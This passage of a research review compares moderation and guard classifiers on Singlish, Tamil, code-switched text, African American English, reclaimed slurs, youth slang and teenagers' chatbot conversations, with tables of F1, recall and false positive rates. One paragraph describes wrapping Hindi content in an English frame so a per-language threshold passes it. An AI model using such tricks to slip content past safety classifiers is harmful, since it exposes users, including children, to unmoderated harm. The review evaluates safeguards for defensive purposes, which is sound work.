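| OpenAI Moderation | 0.640 | 0.074 | 0.771 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.625 | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.606 | 0.730 | 0.775 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.552 | 0.473 | 0.822 |

A good English score is poor evidence that a classifier can handle a local variety such as Singlish. Llama Guard 3 has the best English score but the worst Singlish one. LionGuard 2 has the best Singlish score by a wide margin, though it comes last on English by a very narrow one.

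Part of LionGuard 2's lead on RabakBench probably comes from the two using the same harm categories. The gap was much smaller on a separate Singlish hate speech test, where OpenAI's service scored 0.896 and LionGuard 2 scored 0.988. F1 also does not show whether the general-purpose classifiers missed harmful Singlish or flagged harmless Singlish.

The Tamil results are easier to interpret. OpenAI's service scored 0.074 on RabakBench and even less on two other Tamil tests. With scores that low, it must have missed nearly all the harmful messages, unless nearly every flag it raised was wrong. LionGuard 2 was also weak in Tamil, and the only Tamil in its training data was what Singaporeans mix into Singlish. When the developers added machine-translated Tamil and Malay comments, the scores fell. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that these had lost the abuse or got the context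 wrong.

Tan and colleagues also trained the same design on different data. Its average F1 was 0.803 with Singaporean comments alone, 0.453 with public English datasets alone, and 0.815 with both. Real text from the service's intended users helped far more than general-purpose safety data. Something similar might hold for children's messages, though that is a guess.

The effects of dialect and bad spelling can also add up. Random character errors in the Singlish texts lowered the score of OpenAI's service by another 0.118, but that of LionGuard 2 by only 0.015.

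### Code-switched text

*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most research on code-switching pairs English with one other language. People online also often write one language in another's script, such as Hindi in Latin letters. These words usually have no agreed spelling, so the same word appears in many forms, and models split it into pieces inconsistently.

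*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven classifiers on three versions of one safety test: the English original, a translation, and a version that mixes languages within a text. The table gives F1 scores.

| Classifier | English | Translated | Code-switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.851 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.870 | 0.812 | 0.838 |
| PolyGuard-Smol | 0.847 | 0.729 | 0.803 |
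| Aegis Defensive | 0.839 | 0.752 | 0.804 |
| DuoGuard | 0.834 | 0.591 | 0.735 |
| MD-Judge | 0.830 | 0.425 | 0.741 |
| Google moderation | 0.745 | 0.736 | 0.729 |
| OpenAI Omni Moderation | 0.733 | 0.638 | 0.681 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.674 | 0.622 | 0.669 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.592 |
| Perspective API | 0.312 | 0.261 | 0.273 |

All eleven classifiers scored lower on the code-switched text than on English, by between 0.005 and 0.099, but all except Google's scored higher on it than on the full translation. The remaining English words probably help the classifier. This is mildly good news for bilingual children whose other language the classifier handles poorly, at least when the important words are in English. However, the code-switched text was adapted from English, and real bilingual teenagers may well switch at different points.

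Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports recall and false positives separately for Tuteliq Detect, a commercial classifier. The test used 2,332 invented messages about bullying, gambling harm and four kinds of fraud or manipulation. The harmless messages were deliberately hard to classify, and many reused the topic and wording of harmful ones. Surzhyk is an everyday mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

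| Text | Items | False positive rate, % | Recall, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1,410 | 1.3 (0.7–2.4) | 88.6 (86.1–90.7) |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 4.3 (2.1–8.7) | 92.6 (87.8–95.6) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 0.8 (0.1–4.6) | 94.1 (88.3–97.1) |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 0.0 (0.0–7.6) | 97.9 (89.1–99.6) |
| Ukrainian–Russian | 84 | 0.0 (0.0–8.4) | 95.2 (84.2–98.7) |
| Ukrainian–English | 85 | 2.3 (0.4–12.1) | 100.0 (91.6–100.0) |
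| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 83 | 0.0 (0.0–8.6) | 97.6 (87.7–99.6) |

The classifier did not miss more harm in mixed text than in English. It may not have been better at mixed text either, because the mixed messages have no English versions to compare them with and could simply be easier. The translated messages can be compared in 238 pairs, each with an English and a Ukrainian version. The classifier was right only on the English version in four pairs and only on the Ukrainian version in seven, which is no real difference.

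All the false positives on original Ukrainian were harmful texts that the generator had edited just enough to make them harmless. The classifier flagged 7 of 36 such messages in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English. Tuzhykov could not tell whether the classifier had misclassified the Ukrainian messages or the edits had left some harm in them.

This is weak evidence against the idea that mixing languages hides harm. Language models wrote every message, and nearly all came from two model families. On a small English set from a third family, recall was only 68%. Only 15 of the Surzhyk items concern bullying, and some of those are harmless. A company that Tuteliq had engaged commissioned and paid for the study, although Tuteliq had no editorial control.

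Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found worse results when they ran five open systems, ranging from a word list to two current guard models, on public hate speech tests in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranks hateful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages, but were still close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, so they have a commercial interest in finding faults in other approaches. The Hindi result is still concerning, because many young people type Hindi in Latin letters.

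Mixed text can also cause the wrong threshold to be applied to a classifier's score. An operator may set a different threshold for each language because scores run higher in some languages than in others. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested this on a model that rates chatbot answers. Half of the items passed in pure English, and half passed in pure Hindi. When the researchers put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector classified the whole text as English, and 75% passed the more lenient English threshold. A safety classifier with a threshold for each language could let harmful messages through in the same way.

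### African American English

Sabadin and colleagues describe two 2019 studies showing that hate speech classifiers wrongly penalized African American English. Maarten Sap's team found that text with features of the dialect was more likely to be labelled "toxic" in widely used training data. Classifiers trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. Annotators labelled fewer tweets offensive when the team told them which dialect each tweet was probably written in, so part of the problem was in the labels. Thomas Davidson's team trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English.

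Those classifiers are obsolete, but similar ones are still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a popular free classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for standard English. The median for African American English was about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores produced most of the gap.

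The comparison has major weaknesses. Ghimire treated every tweet as harmless, and another program had guessed each tweet's dialect. The two sets of tweets also differ in content. If one contains more swearing, toxic-bert would give it higher scores even without dialect bias.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the content problem by using paired texts in the two varieties. It tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and are not safety classifiers. On average, these models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately in African American English. That loss is modest next to the twofold gap of 2019, but the two figures measure different things.

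Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial classifiers on hate speech datasets and examined 928 of their wrongful flags by hand. Dialect explained 1% of Google's wrongful flags and 5 to 7% of the other services'. These percentages don't measure how often harmless posts in dialect are flagged. If very few of the harmless posts were in dialect, even 5% of the errors could mean that a large share of those posts were wrongly flagged.

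### Fairness audits of commercial services

Two audits from 2025 compare how commercial services treat comments about different groups. This question is separate from dialect, because anyone can write about a group, but it matters to gay or disabled children who write about their own lives.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google Cloud and Clarifai, as well as the Perspective API. Their simplest measure is the difference between the shares of comments about each group that a service flags, where zero means equal treatment. A second measure makes the same comparison among comments that are similarly positive or negative about the group. OpenAI's service treated groups least equally and Google's most equally. All four services treated groups least equally when the groups were defined by sexual orientation.

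A service that treats groups equally can still be inaccurate. One that flags nearly everyone, for example, will look fair by this measure. Google's service came close to a baseline that labels comments at random, which treats groups equally but is useless. Hartmann and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 58% of harmless comments in a set of long comments and 77% in a set of short posts.

The audits also disagree about OpenAI's service. Hartmann and colleagues swapped the name of a minority group for that of a majority group in otherwise identical sentences, and OpenAI's scores changed the least of the five services. Achara and Chhabra compared different comments about each group, so some of the gap they found could reflect real differences in how nasty the comments were. Swapping names is the better test of whether the word itself triggers a flag. But both audits found the worst results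 for sexual orientation or LGBT people, and that finding is fairly solid because they reached it with different methods.

Newer guard models have a similar problem. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026) tested three on web sentences that at least one older filter had flagged. The guard models flagged sentences that mention transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that identify people as cisgender (not transgender). Two annotators would have kept 91% of the guard-flagged sentences in a sample of 500. The share is probably lower in ordinary text, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

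Results also depend heavily on the product used. *Model-Dependent Moderation* compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems gave identical text markedly different scores, especially for certain groups, so one app could remove a teenager's post about being gay that another would allow.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some communities have reclaimed slurs used against them, and their members now use these words among themselves with affection or pride. *HateCheck*, one of the older hate speech tests, includes harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues note that the four detectors classified only about 18 to 40% of these sentences correctly, and that the two commercial detectors did worst. Yet the same detectors handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They had presumably seen plenty of friendly swearing in training but very few reclaimed slurs,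 so better training data might help.

The problem persists. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general language models, and the older Perspective API on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, the f-word and the b-word). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

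Cohen's kappa measured agreement with the community's majority, with 0 the level expected by chance and 1 perfect agreement. Over all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, every model but one had a negative kappa, and the exception reached only 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. As a group, systems built for moderation did no better than general language models.

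The test is somewhat unfair to the models. The annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a model cannot determine from the post alone. Chance and Chang also counted any flag from Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although these systems only classify whether a text is unsafe. WildGuard was also designed for chatbot conversations, not social media posts. Even so, a system that flags 100% of the reclaimed uses is clearly reacting to the word itself.

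Chance and Chang then tried to fix the problem by explaining reclaimed use in the instructions. This raised F1 for four models and lowered it for two. ShieldGemma improved the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, but it gave lower scores to derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones. It had become more lenient without getting much better at telling the two apart, so a service that made this change would also miss more real abuse.

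### Missed harm and wrongful flags

Sabadin and colleagues argue that both failures come from relying on wording. A classifier that does this will flag harmless speech that resembles abuse and miss abuse in words it has not learned. They admit that the evidence for the two failures comes mostly from different populations. In their own test, one of the five systems did worst on the same language for both failures, which is weak support for a shared cause.

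The evidence for wrongful flags is stronger. It runs from 2019 to 2026 and covers free classifiers, commercial services and guard models. It is especially consistent for reclaimed slurs and for writing about LGBT people. It is weaker for ordinary African American English, where the most direct tests use old classifiers. How often current guard models wrongly flag everyday messages in that dialect is still unknown.

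The evidence that classifiers miss harm varies by language. It is strong for Tamil in OpenAI's service. For code-switched text, the PolyGuard comparison shows mostly small losses, which could reflect either missed harm or wrongful flags, and Tuzhykov's test shows no loss of recall. There is hardly any evidence for African American English, because the studies looked at wrongful flags or at tweets that the researcher assumed were harmless, so they cannot show whether a classifier catches a threat or a cry for help in the dialect.

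Hartmann and colleagues show that a service can miss too much hate in one kind of text and flag too much harmless material in another, so no single threshold can fix both problems. On machine-written text, where the hate mostly avoids slurs, the Perspective API missed 75% of hateful items and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. On short, explicit posts, it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 42%.

Sabadin and colleagues also found that when a test reports only false positives, the language a system handles worst can appear to be the one it treats most fairly.

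### From these writers to children

This research probably matters for children, for two reasons. Much of the slang that English-speaking teenagers use comes from African American English. One of Ghimire's sample tweets, for example, contains "bae", a word that spread to teenagers of every background. Many children also speak one language at home and another at school, and mix the two when they write to siblings or friends.

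The studies above do not separate the effects of vocabulary and grammar, so it is unclear how far the dialect findings extend. If vocabulary triggers the flags, white teenagers who have picked up the slang may be wrongly flagged too, but if grammar does, as in Ghimire's example "She at the library studying", the problem falls mainly on children who speak the dialect. With reclaimed slurs, the word itself clearly matters, so Black teenagers who use the n-word among friends are at risk of wrongful flags.

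None of these tests contains a message known to come from a child. The writers are adults, people of unknown age on Twitter, Reddit and forums, or language models. False positives on minority teenagers' slang did appear in tests with young people as judges, so there is some evidence for the concern. Children may also mix languages differently from the adults on Singaporean forums, and their slang may be newer than anything in these datasets.

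Most of these tests also concern hate speech and toxicity, where classifiers typically err by mistaking a rude or unfamiliar word for an attack. A child who discloses self-harm in a mixture of Hindi and English may use no rude words at all, so the greater danger is probably that the classifier will miss the disclosure. The poor results on Tamil and on Hindi in Latin letters are more relevant to that risk than the long record of wrongful flags on African American English.

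## Tests on youth slang with young people as judges

An adult who misreads a slang phrase usually doesn't notice the mistake, so a good test of youth slang needs answers that young people have checked. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) built such a test for the slang of Generation Alpha, people born from 2010 to 2024. Mehta, a member of that generation, was a middle school student in California.

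### The Generation Alpha study

Mehta and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions from games, social media and video platforms, and asked 24 children aged 11 to 14 in focus groups how they use them. In the test, 24 children, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models interpreted the expressions. The researchers asked the models what each expression means, how its meaning varies between platforms, and what safety concerns it could raise. The table gives the percentage of answers that the researchers judged correct.

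| Group | Safety | Context | Basic meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 92.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude | 42.3 | 56.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | 38.4 | 52.3 | 64.2 |
| Moderators | 38.0 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini | 36.2 | 48.7 | 62.4 |
| Parents | 35.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3 | 32.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 |

The models did about as well as the moderators on safety, and most did better on context. Both were far behind the children.

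The models' scores also varied with the kind of risk. They recognized 66 to 76% of direct risks, such as calling someone an "NPC" (a background character in a game), but 38 to 49% of masked risks, such as "is it acoustic" (a play on "autistic"). They recognized 32 to 42% of expressions that had become harmful over time.

### "Let him cook"

The study's main example is "let him cook", which roughly means "leave him alone, he's about to do something impressive". In one gaming chat, players admire a streamer who builds very well. One writes "let him cook", and another predicts that the streamer will win the tournament.

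In a second chat, a player scoffs that somebody "thinks he can 1v1 me" (beat him in a one-on-one match). Another replies "Let him cook lmaoo". The first player predicts an "L" (a loss), followed by a row of skull emoji, which here signal mocking laughter.

A classifier that scores one message at a time receives almost the same words from both chats. The "lmaoo" is a weak clue, since friends also laugh while praising each other. Most of the evidence is in the message before and the messages after, so a service that scores each message on arrival would have to score this one again once the later messages came in. Even with the whole exchange, the second chat could be ordinary trash talk between friends rather than bullying.

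The models never had to make this choice, because the published prompts contain only the expression, without any surrounding conversation. A model could correctly answer that "let him cook" is sometimes praise and sometimes mockery and still pick the wrong sense in a real chat, or it could leave out the mocking sense but recognize it when the chat includes the skull emojis.

### What the scores measure

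The children saw screenshots and hypothetical interactions, the parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the moderators judged standardized cases. Some of the gap between the children and everyone else could come from these differences in task.

Mehta and Giunchiglia also scored the models against interpretations that Generation Alpha participants had validated, so the children's 92% partly measures how well children agree with each other. This is defensible for the meaning of slang, because children are the authority on their own slang. It is less convincing for safety, because an 11-year-old may know what "keep it lowkey" means without recognizing it as a groomer's request for secrecy.

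The safety question called for "any potential safety concerns", and the study reports no separate score for harmless expressions, so a model that reported a concern for every expression could have scored well. The study lists "You passed the vibe check" as a grooming indicator, but children presumably often say it to each other, so a classifier that flagged it would raise many false alarms.

There was no comparison with adult slang either. Models might be just as bad at spotting veiled insults in office emails, which would mean the problem is veiled insults rather than youth language.

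Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. GPT-4's overall safety score is 38.4%, but its scores for the three kinds of risk are 72.4%, 45.6% and 38.2%. These would average 38.4% only if nearly all the items were of the last kind, and Mehta and Giunchiglia put only 43.4% of their expressions in the corresponding category. The other three models show the same pattern. The reported share of children who were reluctant to discuss worrying interactions with their parents, 76%, also doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 24 children. There may be innocent explanations, such as different scoring rules, but the decimals deserve little weight.

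It is still believable that children understood their own slang much better than adults or the models of the time did. That is a good reason to involve them in testing, but it doesn't show that a safety classifier misses 60% of the danger in children's messages.

Mehta and Giunchiglia also report that expressions common in minority communities had 23% higher false positive rates. This figure does not seem to come from their test. Measuring a false positive rate requires harmless messages and a decision to flag or pass each one, but these models only explained phrases. In describing their method, they mention no minority variants and nothing to compare them with. The claim appears beside citations of earlier papers on moderation. The same problem affects two nearby figures, a 31% higher misclassification rate for discussions of identity and 42% lower accuracy on harassment of marginalized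 groups. Minority teenagers may well get more false flags, but the evidence for that comes from the tests on adults' dialect and reclaimed slurs.

### Slang in translation

Some services translate messages before classifying them, and slang can lose its meaning in translation. Ishita and Mamidi (2025), in *The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang*, translated more than 100 terms from English into Hindi with Google Translate, ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and DeepSeek v3. Twenty-one people, mostly from the older end of Generation Alpha, had sorted the terms into categories. The researchers checked the translations by hand, using native speakers' judgements.

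The researchers attribute 89% of the errors to missed cultural meaning. The systems mistranslated 73% of gaming terms and 68% of mental health terms. They translated "GOAT" (greatest of all time) as the animal and "bet", which signals agreement, as a gamble. For "This outfit is so basic", Google Translate used a word meaning "fundamental", while Gemini came closer with "ordinary".

The mental health result is the most relevant to safety, but it's hard to interpret. The paper gives no overall error rate for each system, and some of its marking is strict, such as counting "suspicious" as an error for "sus" when that is more or less what it means. Many of the terms also aren't new. "Noob" and "L8R" are older than the children, so a system that got them wrong didn't do so because they were too recent.

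### Newer models

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the Generation Alpha test on current models with children as judges. The closest studies test other kinds of slang.

In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked four models to define queer slang, which overlaps with teenage slang in words such as "slay", "tea" and "bae". They checked samples of 50 definitions by hand. Given only the word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined 70% correctly and Llama 4 Scout 64%. The models often gave the everyday meaning of words such as "bear".

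*KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in newspapers between 2020 and 2024. GPT-5.4's definitions averaged 7.5 out of 10 when it was given only the word. The test leaves out old words with new meanings, the Korean equivalents of "cook" in English slang. Those are probably harder for a classifier because their spelling doesn't signal the change.

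How well a model appears to know slang depends on the task. In *Far Out* (2026), small models tried to fill gaps in sentences with Australian and Indian English slang. Their average accuracy was at most 0.13 when they had to supply the word, but up to 0.8 when they could choose from a list. In *CNeo-Bench* (2026), models likewise described new Chinese expressions correctly but often failed to produce the original forms behind them. A safety classifier only has to understand slang, so tests that ask a model to produce it overstate the problem.

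*The Slang Gap* (Montes Delijorge, 2026) describes how three unnamed chatbots replied to risky test prompts written in youth slang. It gives no scores and comes from a company that sells safety testing, so it is at best a reason for independent researchers to run a proper test.

### How slang ages

A new term usually starts in a small community. In *From Utterances to Networks*, Wang, Underwood and Sun (2026) followed slang through 54 Reddit communities and found that it spread further when its users linked otherwise separate groups, and less far when it was used heavily within one tightly connected group. Outside events also affected usage. When a game released a new mode, use of the matching slang term jumped and then levelled off.

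As a term spreads, its meaning can change. According to *Generation Alpha Slang* (2025), these children adopted or adapted many of their terms from slightly older peers in Generation Z. Mehta and Giunchiglia describe "sigma" as first a personality type, then praise for gaming skill, and then a put-down in some communities. They put the pace of change at two or three new meanings a month but don't explain how they counted. A model that interprets a word correctly in its older sense may therefore misinterpret a ten-year-old's use of it with high confidence.

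Training data lag behind changes in slang. A language model learns from text up to a cutoff date, its developer releases it months later, and a service may then use it for years. A trained classifier takes even longer to catch up because someone has to collect and label examples of the new usage.

A model may not learn a slang word well even if the word appeared before its training cutoff. Most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested came out after most of the Korean words had appeared, yet their definitions were worse for the more recent words. The researchers suggest that new words are rare in the training text. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) also point out in *IYKYK* that developers often remove toxic text before training. That could leave a model with many examples of a term's friendly use and few of its cruel use.

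### Measured decay

*HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance when hate speech classifiers were tested on text written long before or after their training data. New slang may explain only a small part of these drops.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) report the most detailed measurements in *No Time Like the Present*. They used 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, of which moderators had rejected 16,850. They trained one classifier only on comments from before the test period and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They then tested both on the same comments, which were in neither training set.

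| Test month | F1, older comments only | F1, whole period | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

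Both classifiers got worse, so the later comments were probably harder in general, and the gap between them is the better measure of ageing. The gap averaged about 0.04 in the first four months, with no upward trend, and about 0.10 from March, when the pandemic made words such as "corona" and "lockdown" common in the comments. Justen and colleagues also trained classifiers on single four-month periods and found that F1 dropped by up to 0.31 on later comments. The period from March 2020 again gave especially low scores.

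Slang rarely changes as abruptly as the news did in March 2020, so the figure of 0.04 is probably more relevant to slang. These classifiers also worked from counts of common words and word pairs, so unlike a language model, they could not infer an unknown word's meaning from the words around it.

Justen and colleagues cite one earlier measurement, on Italian tweets. The F1 scores of classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 fell over six months of tests in 2018 and 2019, by 0.23 for a BERT model and 0.28 for an older design.

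*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. Its training data run to October 2023, so the model was not out of date. The researchers suspect that language models rely too much on older meanings of words.

Most of the fall is probably because F1 drops when harmful items become rarer. One small model in the test apparently called every post harmless, and its scores imply that about 50% of the 2017 posts were hateful but only about 29% of the 2022 posts. A rough calculation from those shares and GPT-4o's published scores suggests that it caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, but wrongly flagged about 36% of the harmless ones in 2022, up from about 31% in 2017.

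Di Bonaventura and colleagues' second experiment isolates the effect of new words better. They used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that one had an ordinary word and the other a recent coinage with the same meaning. Swapping the word changed GPT-4o's label in 9.4% of pairs and the Perspective API's in 2.9%. Six of the 20 systems changed their labels in more than 10% of pairs. The published rates don't show how many of the changes were from harmful to harmless.

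The systems' rankings on four standard hate speech tests did not predict their rankings in either experiment. A good score on an established test is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's classifier can handle current slang.

All of this concerns hate and abuse in text written mostly or entirely by adults. Nobody seems to have tracked a classifier's performance on children's slang from month to month, or checked whether it declines faster on that slang than on plain misspellings.

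### Definitions and context at run time

An operator can teach a model a new word without retraining it, by adding a definition or some example messages to the model's instructions each time the word comes up.

De Kock and colleagues tried this with slang from Incels, a misogynist forum. Without help, models can get such slang badly wrong. For example, Llama 3.3 defined "roping", the forum's word for suicide, as forming romantic relationships. The table compares Llama 3.3's definitions with and without ten example posts. It also includes the two 2026 studies, which supplied one example sentence.

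| Study | Model | Word alone | With examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de Kock and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | 44.7% correct | 90.3% correct |
| Denitto and Savoldi | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% correct | 100% correct |
| Denitto and Savoldi | Llama 4 Scout | 64% correct | 90% correct |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 7.5 out of 10 | 8.7 out of 10 |

The gains are large, and in the Korean test the examples also reduced the model's disadvantage on newer words. Some of the improvement in the first three rows comes from the instructions given with the examples, which described the kind of slang to expect. Claude may also have seen many of the example sentences in training, since in a separate check it picked out the original wording of about 60% of them from altered versions.

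Examples help only if they show the word in the relevant sense. Incels users also use "apache" as a transphobic joke, but all ten example posts for that word happened to be about helicopters.

Wang and colleagues tested a task closer to what a classifier does. They gave small open models a real Reddit comment and the community's own definition of a term, and asked whether the comment used the term in that sense. The best model, Gemma-4-E4B, reached an F1 of 93% with a single term and 84% when it had to work through the community's glossary. The results show that a small model can use such definitions, but not how much they help, because the study had no condition without them.

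It also suggests a workable design in which a simple word search finds messages that contain a glossary term and passes each one to the model with only the relevant entries. Wang and colleagues processed 10,000 samples in about four minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly 150,000 an hour. A game with three million chat lines an hour would need about 20 such processors if every line contained a glossary term, and far fewer in practice.

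The word search isn't enough on its own. When Denitto and Savoldi searched Urban Dictionary for their queer terms, 58% of the sentences they found used the word in an unrelated sense. The word search would also miss slang that a child has misspelled.

Better definitions do not guarantee better safety decisions. When de Kock and colleagues asked models whether a word was forum slang, adding example posts raised recall but lowered precision. Chance and Chang found that an explanation of reclaimed slurs made ShieldGemma more lenient towards real abuse as well. A glossary of youth slang could likewise make a classifier more or less likely to flag every message with a listed word. To test this, researchers would have to run the same classifier on whole messages from children, with and without the glossary, and report recall and the false positive rate for each.

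The alternative is to retrain the classifier. De Kock and colleagues continued training a small model on about nine million Incels posts, which raised its F1 score from 0.65 to 0.68 on judging whether extremist content calls for intervention. In Justen and colleagues' data, classifiers trained on recent comments did nearly as well on older ones, so retraining on new text may only slightly reduce performance on old slang.

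A classifier needs the surrounding messages to identify a phrase like "let him cook" as praise or mockery. A glossary entry would have to list both meanings, and retraining would not remove the need for context.

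## Tests on young people's conversations with chatbots

In tests built from young people's chats with chatbots, existing guard models miss most of the harmful items. The way young people write may not be the only reason. Even with a glossary of teenagers' words, a guard model may still pass a message if its policy doesn't cover the harm.

### The YouthSafe study

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses real chats donated by young people. Fifteen people in the United States, 11 aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21, exported their histories from ChatGPT, Character.ai and similar services and chose which parts to share. The researchers split the 344 conversations into 3,999 snippets, each containing one message and its reply. Three researchers labelled the snippets using a list of 91 risks and marked 918 snippets (23%) as unsafe.

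Many risks were rare or absent in these chats, so the researchers also used language models to write conversations between a teenager and a chatbot. GPT-4o generated the scenarios, and DeepSeek R1 wrote the dialogue because it refused less often. This added 8,450 snippets, 79% of them unsafe.

The test set has 2,921 snippets, 797 real and 2,124 synthetic. Yu and colleagues ran five existing classifiers on it with their usual harm categories, then reran the three guard models among them with the study's own categories in the instructions. They built their own guard model, YouthSafe, by further training NVIDIA's Aegis on the rest of the data. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

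| Classifier | Categories | Recall, % | False positive rate, % | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Moderation | Its own | 5 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its own | 8 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | The study's | 8 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Perspective API | Its own | 23 | 17 | 0.35 |
| WildGuard | Its own | 35 | 6 | 0.51 |
| WildGuard | The study's | 44 | 10 | 0.59 |
| Aegis | Its own | 45 | 12 | 0.59 |
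| Aegis | The study's | 66 | 23 | 0.74 |
| YouthSafe | The study's | 89 | 21 | 0.88 |
| Flagging everything | None | 100 | 100 | 0.78 |

OpenAI's service missed 95% of the unsafe snippets. That is a striking number, but it is not evidence that the service misread teenagers' language.

### Policy gaps and language gaps

A classifier has a policy gap if its categories don't include a harm, and a language gap if they do but the classifier misreads the words. Spelling and slang can cause only a language gap. A policy gap calls for new categories, while a language gap calls for better training data or definitions.

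The older guards' policies don't cover many of the risks in the study, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, undue influence and bad advice. OpenAI's service has no category for misinformation and bad advice, and it missed 99% of the snippets about them. The guards did better on toxic or abusive language, a standard moderation category, but Aegis still missed 30% of it and OpenAI's service missed 75%. Policy gaps therefore probably don't explain every miss.

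The category names can be misleading. OpenAI's service, Perspective and Llama Guard 3 each missed more than 84% of a category that combines self-harm, grooming and mental health. But one snippet in that category shows a young person telling a role-play character about being bullied and the character replying rather coldly, which an ordinary self-harm policy would not cover.

In another snippet, a young person hopes to marry a girl, and the chatbot replies that with enough effort it might well happen. Yu and colleagues label this as undue influence, though many people would call it harmless. In both snippets the supposed harm is in the chatbot's reply, which contains no childish spelling. The label applies to the whole exchange, and they report no separate results for snippets where the problem was the young person's own words.

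The researchers changed Aegis's categories but not the text, which partly tests whether the categories caused its misses. Its recall rose from 45% to 66%, or about 400 more unsafe snippets, so the original categories probably accounted for some of the misses. However, Aegis also flagged about 110 more safe snippets. The area under its precision-recall curve, which measures how well its scores separate unsafe from safe snippets across all thresholds, barely changed (0.850 to 0.856). Much of the gain therefore resembles what a lower threshold would have achieved. Still, about 78% of the extra flags were correct, compared with the 52% expected if Aegis had picked at random from the snippets it previously passed.

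Llama Guard 3's results hardly changed with the new categories. *TRACE* (2026) lists it as a model that does not support custom categories, so this result is weak evidence about whether it could interpret the snippets. *TRACE* lists WildGuard as lacking this support too, yet WildGuard's recall rose by nine points.

Classifiers can also have low recall on text that children didn't write. apgard's *YouthSafe Bench #1*, which is unrelated to Yu and colleagues' YouthSafe study, tested classifiers on simulated answers from AI toys to children aged 3 to 11. Of 46 dangerous answers, OpenAI's service caught one, the commercial service Hive six, and Llama Guard 4 17 after apgard gave it the relevant policy. apgard's own classifier caught 28. The company sells moderation for children's products and published no false positive rates, so the ranking deserves little trust. But the very low recall of OpenAI's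 service is similar to its result in Yu and colleagues' study.

### Base rates and false alarms

Of the 2,921 test snippets, 1,852 are unsafe, a base rate of 63%. A program that flagged everything would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 63%, so its F1 would be

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.634 \times 1}{0.634 + 1} \approx 0.78.$$

This is higher than the F1 of every existing guard in the test, with or without the new categories. When most items are harmful, flagging liberally tends to raise F1, so a lower score doesn't mean a guard is useless. OpenAI's service, for instance, flagged less than 1% of the safe snippets.

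The donated chats have a base rate of 23%. If YouthSafe kept the same recall and false positive rate on them, its precision would fall from 88% to about 56%, and its F1 to about 0.68. It would still be clearly useful, since flagging everything would give an F1 of only 0.37, but nearly half its flags would be wrong. Under the same assumption, more than half the flags from Aegis with the new categories would be wrong.

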